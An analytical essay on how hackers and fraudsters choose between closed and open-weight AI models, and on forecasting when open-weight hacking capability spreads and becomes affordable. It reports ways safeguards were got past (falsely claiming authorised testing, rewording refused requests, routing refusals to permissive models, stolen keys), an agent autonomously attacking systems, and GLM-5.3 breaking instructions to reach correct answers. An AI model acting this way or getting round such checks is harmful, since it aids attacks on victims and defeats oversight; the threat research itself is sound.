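On cost alone, a lone operator who wants a large open-weight model should buy tokens from a host, and the best-documented hacker to use one did so. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (July 2026) covers an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Chinese-speaking hacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands and use tools without step-by-step instructions, and gave it orders over the messaging app Telegram. Every model that Unit 42 lists ran on somebody else's machines. The DeepSeek requests went straight to DeepSeek's own API, and another tool reached Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, all Chinese models, through Alibaba's API.

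Logs from 7 May show that, after a single instruction, the agent searched an index of internet-connected systems for a product with a known flaw. It found 84 copies and tried a published attack, which failed because of how their owners had configured them. It then compared ten other products and chose n8n, a popular automation tool with 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the open form that the attack needed.

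The agent's attacks compromised nobody. Working manually, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven other systems. Those were the only confirmed successes among the more than 460 targets Unit 42 counted across both methods, a rate of about 3%. The true number may be higher, because the hacker had deleted a list of further targets.

Unit 42 thinks that the hacker chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model available. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. The hacker's Claude Code history has only ten entries, nearly all connection tests, so it does not show how Claude would have responded to a request for an attack. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had full access to the folders where the hacker developed attack code, and Unit 42 notes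 that these folders match the campaigns that succeeded. A closed model may therefore have helped with the only attacks that worked, but the hacker had limited the storage of Codex's responses.

The hacker routed Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, which Unit 42 interprets as an attempt to avoid being traced. But Western developers restrict access from China, where the hacker lived, so the hacker may have needed a proxy anyway. The direct connection to DeepSeek is better evidence of the hacker's priorities, since it let a Chinese company see requests to attack Chinese systems.

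### Chinese state-linked groups and the absence of Kimi K3

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found a similar preference among hackers working for the Chinese state. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported TeamT5's estimate that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malware. The full story, which NDTV carries as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, gives examples. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code, Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's domains, and Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 had obtained some of the hackers' scripts and logs but could not always identify the model, and the story does not specify whether the groups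 used DeepSeek's service or private copies.

The doubling is weak evidence of what AI contributed. Groups that were already expanding may have been quicker to adopt AI, and TeamT5 doesn't compare them with groups that didn't use it. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has a similar problem. The American security company counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, but that number would rise as more groups adopted AI even if none of them attacked more often.

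Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards, whereas Western models are in demand but their safeguards take much more effort to bypass. The researchers also mentioned DeepSeek's low running cost. They had recorded no incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, a more capable model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run.

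Price is a doubtful explanation if the hackers were buying tokens. The 2,500-step agent job priced earlier costs $106 on Kimi K3, compared with about $8 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at July rates, but even $106 is a small sum in this market. CyCraft, another security firm, found a startup of about ten people selling hacking software to at least four groups for between $44,500 and $74,000. The expense would be a real obstacle only to running K3 privately. A simpler explanation is that TeamT5 had little time to catch anyone using K3. When Bloomberg published, Moonshot had been selling access to the model for less than six weeks, and its weights had been public for about four.

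Despite the preference for DeepSeek, hackers also used closed models. TeamT5 says that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company, after falsely telling the model that the user was an engineer running a security test. The startup that CyCraft discovered used ChatGPT to build a tool for decrypting messages stolen from an employee of a Western think tank.

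### Using a closed model until it refuses

Some of the groups that would gain most from a private server have relied on closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude to monitor whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild the malware when they did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese-speaking group ran teams of Claude agents against about fifty organisations and kept a separate programme searching for unknown flaws in security software. Both operations ran continuously for long periods, and self-hosting is cheaper for that kind of use.

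Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. The safeguards may have turned hackers away, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some of them.

One biology platform shows how users combine models. It served dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Its developers got access through resellers and accounts with invented identities. They also built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model, and their test of the system counted any sensitive request that reached Claude as a failure. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access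 within days. The developers wanted Claude for most of the work and a permissive model only for the rest, so the usage statistics for both models could include the same user.

Refusals do not have this effect when no single request reveals the harm. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks. The instructions Claude received resembled those for an ordinary role-play service. The studio also used a small model from another company to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to edit pictures.

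The cost of running an open-weight model does not explain why the studio used Claude for the conversations. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly two a second. One H100, rented for about $1,300 for those two weeks, could have handled that volume running a small model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The studio instead bought access to Claude from Chinese resellers. It may have wanted better conversation or less technical work, or the resellers may have charged very little.

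### Stolen and resold access

The cost comparison so far assumes that users pay for their tokens, but someone with a stolen API key can use a closed model for almost nothing while the key's owner is billed. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a company's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties and media used only stolen keys for a month. The hacker wrote a program that searched published software packages for keys left in them by mistake, then switched between the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14 of them.

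Anthropic notes that stolen keys can also be sold. Thieves look for them constantly. When CrowdStrike deliberately left credentials in a public GitHub repository, an intruder used them to try to call a Claude model in seven cloud regions.

The table adds theft to the earlier estimates for three malicious buyers. It assumes that a thief spends as much time using the model as a paying customer and has no other concealment costs. The fourth column shows how many hours a month the thief could spend finding keys before the cheapest paid route becomes the better choice.

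| Buyer | Cheapest paid route | Claude Fable 5.2 on stolen keys, before the time spent finding them | Hours available for finding keys | Bill left to the keys' owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | $250 (hosted GLM-5.2) | $200 | half an hour | $122 |
| Underground service | $13,000 (hosted GLM-5.2) | $8,000 | 25 | $12,200 |
| State group | $23,900 (self-hosted GLM-5.2) | $4,000 | about 200 | $122,200 |

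Stolen keys save the heaviest users the most, but those users also run the greatest risk of discovery. A company might overlook an extra $122 on its monthly bill, but not $122,200, so a heavy user needs a steady supply of new keys. Some thieves don't try to avoid notice. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a campaign that abused companies' own AI services and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

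People who can't steal keys can buy access from unauthorised resellers, who get keys from brokers and use each one until it stops working. Buyers risk being cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic login details. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of these "shadow APIs", attributes much of the demand to high prices and to researchers in places where developers restrict access, such as China. Using a reseller is therefore poor evidence of bad intentions. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

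Pooled accounts and free trials also reduce the price of access. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups linked to China. One tried to use a script that opens premium accounts and cancels them immediately. The other used relay software that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that users split the cost.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free allowances, 93% of which date from 2026. About half drew on the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. In about a fifth of the connections the study traced, the software could choose or rotate between accounts. Another such project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a coding assistant. Many people use these tools lawfully, but malicious users can get the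 same free tokens.

Stolen or free access doesn't remove a model's safeguards, so Claude refuses the same requests when someone uses a stolen key. Theft therefore eliminates the price advantage of open-weight models, but they are still more permissive, and the thief still has a reason to send refused requests to another model.

### What criminals discuss and what they buy

The most quoted figure on criminals' preferences is that forum discussions in 2025 mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. CrowdStrike's web page for its annual report says these were criminal forums, but the full report says the posts came from both criminal and non-criminal users. It adds that people often use "ChatGPT" to mean any language model, and that mentions rose mainly when a company released a new version or a service failed. The figure therefore measures fame more than criminal use. CrowdStrike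 also calls DeepSeek "self-hosted", but the hacker in Unit 42's case used it as an online service, so forum mentions of DeepSeek can't show how many people run it themselves.

A more careful study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), used 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of underground forums. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found many people asking for free access to "Dark AI" products, which sellers advertise as models without restrictions, but no significant evidence that anyone succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one much-reported product conceded that it was just an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model with six billion parameters.

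The study also found that safeguards were working. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for getting round closed models' refusals were hard to find and stopped working within days. Many said that DeepSeek was less restricted. Others turned to open-weight models that run offline, where a trick keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found these models weaker, slower and demanding on hardware. There was also a lively trade in accounts for the main chatbots.

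Those complaints about offline models predate the large open-weight releases of 2026, which are much more capable but do not fit on a home computer. The researchers also acknowledge that people who use AI successfully may prefer not to say so. They doubt that this explains the lack of such reports, because sellers would have a strong incentive to advertise a method that worked.

Some products sold as private criminal models are commercial services with a new name. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it. A 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, cited in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found only eight underlying services behind 212 that sold access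 to models with their restrictions bypassed. Neither source gives the share of today's "private" models that run on commercial services, but a seller's claim to run a private model is poor evidence that one exists.

Criminals do use some of these products. CrowdStrike found two kinds of ransomware with encryption flaws specific to code templates from WormGPT, a chatbot marketed as unrestricted. The flaws suggest that the buyers lacked the skill to check the code.

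### Looking for private copies

The clearest evidence of criminals adapting models for themselves comes from communities that share child sexual abuse material. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* cites a study which found that these communities retrain models with LoRA, partly to get around built-in restrictions. They have a strong reason to do this privately, since no legitimate host would knowingly sell them the service, and they can do it cheaply because LoRA works on consumer hardware.

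None of the hacking and fraud cases described here involves a confirmed private copy of a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, and none involves an extremist group running a model of any size on its own machines. The closest case is the French-speaking hacker with political targets, who used stolen access to Claude.

Investigators can also see which service malware contacts when it uses a model while running. Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russia, sent Ukrainian officials a program called LAMEHUG, which used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to generate commands for collecting information and documents. A gaming GPU can run a model of about that size, yet the program used a hosted copy through Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group has found other malware that calls Gemini. These cases are weak evidence of where the attackers do the rest of their work, because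 a program on a victim's computer has to reach its model over the internet, and a connection to a well-known service is less likely to look suspicious. LAMEHUG also needed so few tokens that a dedicated server would have made no sense.

Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?* forecasts that mainstream hosted services will remain the most popular, that criminals will run small models such as Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss locally, and that they will mostly use hosting providers to reach the largest open-weight models. The forecast is consistent with the costs of running and renting these models. However, it is a security vendor's prediction, and the observed cases support the parts about hosted access much better than the part about small local models.

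### What the record leaves out

A company that runs a model sees little beyond the requests to its own service. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Chinese hackers who wrote phishing emails, debugged their tools and researched how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm whether the hackers went on to automate the phishing, or with which model. DeepSeek might know, but it did not respond when Bloomberg asked about its use by hackers.

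Investigators who work from the victim's side often cannot identify the model. Google found criminals planning to exploit a previously unknown software flaw with code it is confident an AI model helped to write. Google does not believe the model was Gemini and does not name another. Transmit Security mentions a database-extortion operation in which the security firm Sysdig saw signs of an AI agent but could not tell which model it used. Either group of attackers could have been using a private copy of a model.

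| Observer | What it sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Requests, accounts and payments on their own services | Use of other companies' models and private copies, and misuse that looks harmless |
| Security firms such as Unit 42, TeamT5 and CrowdStrike | Traces on victims' systems, and hackers' files when these leak | Which model a hacker used, and hackers who leave few traces |
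| Researchers who study forums | What people say, ask for and sell | Skilled groups that do not post, and whether talk led to a crime |

Leaked files are especially useful because they don't depend on a provider's logs. Unit 42 learned about its hacker because the AI agent, told to start a file server, shared the hacker's entire home folder, including keys, target lists and session logs. CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of the startup's screenshots. Either leak could have exposed a private model, but both showed people using commercial services. Two cases are too few to settle how common private models are. Even if half of all such operators ran them, two leaks would both show commercial services a quarter of the time. Operators careful enough to run a private model may also be less likely to leak their files.

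The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic benefits if readers conclude that closed models with monitoring are safer than open-weight ones. Unit 42 ends its account with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* warns that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The academic researchers had no such interest, and they found that safeguards make misuse harder even though their paper is largely critical of claims about AI and crime. That finding is therefore better supported than the companies' figures for the growth in attacks.

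### What seems to decide the choice

Most malicious users in these cases wanted the most capable model that would do the task. Some go to great lengths for a more capable model. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. But refusals can matter more than ability. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic attributes this to the stronger safeguards on its better ones. The biology platform's developers used Claude for the tasks it would do and a more permissive model for the rest.

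Convenience and price come next, and they are hard to separate on the evidence available. DeepSeek's service was both cheap and easy to use, so either could explain its popularity. Price seems to matter less than the published rates suggest, since theft, pooled accounts and free trials let people use expensive models without paying. The best evidence that price deters hackers is that Kimi K3 does not appear in TeamT5's records, but there are other explanations for that. The evidence for convenience is somewhat stronger. The dating-app studio could have afforded a private server, and the forum members who tried offline models complained that they were slow and needed demanding hardware.

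Nearly all of these users care about secrecy, but mostly about hiding who they are. Proxies, false identities and stolen keys do this at little cost. Hiding the requests themselves requires a private copy of the model, and few of the known hackers and fraudsters seem to have thought that worth the money and work. The evidence is more likely to understate the desire to hide requests than any other motive, because providers have no record of requests hidden this way.

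This ranking applies to hackers and fraudsters, who can often disguise a harmful request as ordinary work. People who want something that no host would knowingly provide have more reason to prioritize secrecy and avoiding refusals, as the communities that retrained models to make abuse material did. Terrorist groups might do the same, but no case here involves a terrorist group whose choice of model could test that.

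## How forecasters date the spread of a capability

The strongest models start out closed. To estimate when a new capability will spread beyond the closed developers' control, forecasters usually measure the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and add it to the date the closed model appeared.

Claude Mythos Preview gave forecasters a test case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open-weight equivalent would be due in August 2026 if the lag were four months, or in October 2027 if it were eighteen.

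### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the same index to the day the open model's weights became public. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

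After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken K3, the lag would have reached 195 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64, and would have averaged 145 days over that period. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Forecasters who use only release-day figures will therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

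The measured lag also depends on which models are compared. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This would exclude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models in December, 177 days behind. Users who are content with hosted access don't have to wait for the weights. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro in late October, about seven weeks after Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

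Other organisations use different tests and get different lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list called *Open-weight models*, which gives estimates from 2025 and 2026 for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate for hacking.

| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
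| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro across five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability | 3 months |

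### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. One model may be better at hacking than another, so the lag measured for one release does not predict the lag for the next one well.

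UK AISI got its range of four to seven months by giving GLM-5.2 two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some that a technically minded novice could do and others that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it. The second test used simulated networks, and GLM-5.2 got as far through them as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has far fewer networks than tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing in a long job.

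CAISI's eight months is an average over very different subjects. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. But V4 Pro beat the much newer Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It solved 32% of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

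V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets of questions that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often send them to an independent host instead of the developer, and the host's copy may perform worse than the original, according to *How far behind are open models*. That is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. High scores can also mislead. The security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions to reach correct answers, according to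 Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In a separate evaluation, however, the model completed multistage attacks.

Even estimates of how far open-weight models lagged in the past depend on the test. Raschka's index rates Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, as level with GPT-4o, a lag of 71 days. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* used a set of benchmarks from that period and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of about seven months.

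Small differences in score can also mean large differences in time. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so K2.6 could be anywhere from weaker than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, to level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. The average lag over many releases is more reliable, though it hides how much the lag varies between releases.

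### Whether the lag will last

Forecasters who add a lag to a release date assume that the next lag will be like the last one. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, but four to seven months in July 2026.

Mozilla fitted trends to data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task that models can complete. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, which put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

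In *Prediction*, Dborin, a founder of the hosting company Doubleword, forecast that a frontier open-weight model would appear on 3 December 2026. Raschka happened to measure the lag at 93 days on that day.

In April 2026, Nathan Lambert predicted in the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the best open-weight models would soon fall further behind closed models in overall ability, though less so in narrow areas such as coding. By the middle of the year, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he thought the long-term gap depended more on economics than on ability, since developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

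UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July. That supports using a recent lag to forecast a few months ahead, but it is much weaker support for a forecast of several years, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could each stop publishing their best weights.

### What Kimi K3 could not do

A lag estimated from general capability can be badly wrong for a particular ability. Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days earlier, found it well behind the best closed models at hacking.

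The two institutes ran K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also ran it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Models get credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any instructions.

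| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks out of 10 runs | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | not given |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed about 60% as many steps on average as the best closed models. But taking over a network requires the last step, which K3 reached in one run in ten. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the browser flaws, but entirely through partial progress. A lag in months describes that result poorly, because K3 did not yet have the ability.

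The single complete attack still shows that K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it had initial access. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying would need about ten K3 runs per success, compared with about one and a half for the best closed models. K3 would therefore be cheaper per success only if each run cost less than about a sixth as much. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a model that succeeds anywhere from 1% to 40% of the time could plausibly succeed once in ten runs.

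For many malicious users, the practical gap was probably smaller than in these tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap also closed suddenly. K3.1 Pro is about three months newer than K3, and even its filtered version solved more than twice as many tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploit writing. UK AISI then found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Forecasters could not have settled that question by averaging years of steadier progress.

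### When an ability becomes cheap enough

Two dates matter for misuse. The first is when an open-weight model matches a closed one, and the second is when the people who want the capability can afford to run it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs spread an ability. They describe training in two stages. Money buys a number of calculations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and the calculations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

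performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

Computing power gets cheaper over time, and a given capability needs less of it. For image recognition, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computing needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. This is close to the actual decline from 2017 to 2021, when the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5.

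This improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach their earlier level. If only the largest companies can train a model with some dangerous ability this year, a medium-sized company may manage it a few years later and an individual after that, but by then the largest companies will have found new abilities.

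The leaders' advantage lasts only where better performance is still useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly matter. Scam emails may be similar. Puri cites research in which Claude 3.5, now an old model, wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Even a small lead can be valuable in defending systems against break-ins, because defenders can use stronger models to find and repair flaws first. But Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, defenders with a better model may still be unable to stop an attacker with a weaker one.

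The paper's argument is about the cost of training, and the paper acknowledges that a published model removes this cost for everyone else at once. Everyone still has to pay for inference, and the same two effects apply to that cost. An ability that needs a server this year may later run on a desktop computer, while the best models that run on servers improve.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU caught up with frontier performance within a year. Prices per token have also fallen. By Puri's comparison, GPT-4 cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, and GPT-4.1, which performs about as well on many benchmarks, costs about a fifteenth as much. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so the price of that level of ability fell a little less than fourfold a year.

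Puri also estimated the computing needed for harmful campaigns modelled on real ones, including disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning fraud. With models under 30 billion parameters, most of the work fitted on one older data-centre GPU or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten of the older GPUs, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign in the study. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of that size can do all of this work well enough.

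The leading open-weight models have become much harder to run privately. In April 2026 Lambert put the largest at about a trillion parameters. By July, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion, and Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model. Moonshot also charged more than three times as much per token for K3 as for K2.6, released three months earlier, and K3.1 Pro still costs about twice as much as K2.6. A user who always wants the newest open-weight model may therefore pay more each year, even though the previous year's capabilities keep getting cheaper.

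Difficult tasks also use more tokens. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task and 100 million for a run on a simulated network. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an experiment by Lyptus Research on a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex. With two million tokens, the model could complete tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take about 10.5 hours. That is about two and a half times the tokens for each doubling in task length. At that rate, if the price of tokens fell to a quarter, the same budget would cover tasks less than three times as long.

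A forecast of affordability has to specify the task as well as the capability. Writing a phishing email will become cheaper almost automatically as prices fall. The cost of breaking into a large company could stay high for longer, because attackers may spend the savings on longer runs or bigger models.

### Flare's two dates

Flare, which sells threat monitoring, estimated both dates in *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (2026). It wrote on 22 May that an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos Preview was likely within 6 to 18 months, or between November 2026 and November 2027. To estimate when criminals could afford one, Flare took the cost of running a model of that level and applied Epoch AI's estimate of how fast inference costs fall. It concluded that a model able to carry out complete attacks by itself would be available at an acceptable cost within 12 to 18 months, or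 between May and November 2027.

Open-weight models arrived at or before the early end of the first range. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues likened its ability to build complete exploits to Mythos Preview's, though it may have been weaker. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from Barry's October article, that is around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but if they are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, it is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The evidence for K3.1 Pro is stronger, because AISI found it comparable to the later Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, eighteen days before Flare's earliest date.

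The cost forecast was further off. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code that repairs a security flaw before the update reaches users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and exploit it in the meantime. GLM-5.3 did this by itself for six recent versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 of computing each. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords once the victim loaded a web page.

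Flare did not define an acceptable cost, but $1,000 is much less than the $44,500 or more that one Chinese startup charged for hacking software. If $1,000 counts as acceptable, complete exploits became affordable seven to thirteen months before Flare expected. However, working from a published repair, which shows the model where the flaw is, is easier than finding flaws that nobody knew about, the ability that made Mythos Preview notable. A browser exploit is also only one part of the end-to-end attack that Flare had in mind.

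Flare's method probably overestimated the cost because it started from the price of running a closed Mythos-level model. An open-weight model with similar abilities can be much cheaper from the day it is released. GLM-5.3 runs on the same eight-GPU server as GLM-5.2, so users did not have to wait for the price of Anthropic's model to fall.

### Lambert's objections

In an article published the week Mythos was announced, Lambert argued that people who feared an open-weight equivalent were overlooking three requirements. Someone would have to train and release the model, supply the software that lets it use tools, and pay for enough computing to run it. Lambert guessed that leading closed models had three to five trillion parameters and that Mythos Preview might be about twice as large. Running a model with eight trillion parameters would take around a hundred H100s and cost about $10,000 a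 day. Far fewer people could pay that than could download the weights, so the model would help the best attackers without arming "every teenager connected to the internet".

The price is about right for a hundred H100s, which cost $9,400 a day at Sarı's median rent, but developers did not need a model that large. A server for GLM-5.3 costs about $885 a day. K3.1 Pro would fit on two such servers, at about $1,770 a day, if its weights take up as much space as K3's at half a byte per parameter. Most users would not need to rent servers, because hosts sell access to these models by the token. The software was not much of an obstacle either, since the hacker in Unit 42's investigation used a free agent program.

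Lambert had warned readers not to treat the size and price estimates as fact, and other parts of the argument have held up better. Lambert guessed that a model could learn most of the necessary hacking skill by becoming extremely good at coding, which is easier to improve with public data than fields such as medicine or law. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro fits this guess. Most individuals still can't afford a private copy, even at a tenth of Lambert's figure.

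### Whether the question was already moot

By late June some commentators thought the debate over restricting powerful hacking tools was settled. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that governments could no longer keep these tools from malicious users and should concentrate on stronger defences. It based this partly on an independent evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 performed competitively on structured security tasks with closed models released one or two months earlier, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

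Uren also described a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS recovered the hacker's files and found that vague, unskilled instructions were often enough. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and said the work was authorised. Uren thought the same person could by then have done as well with Qwen 3.6 running locally.

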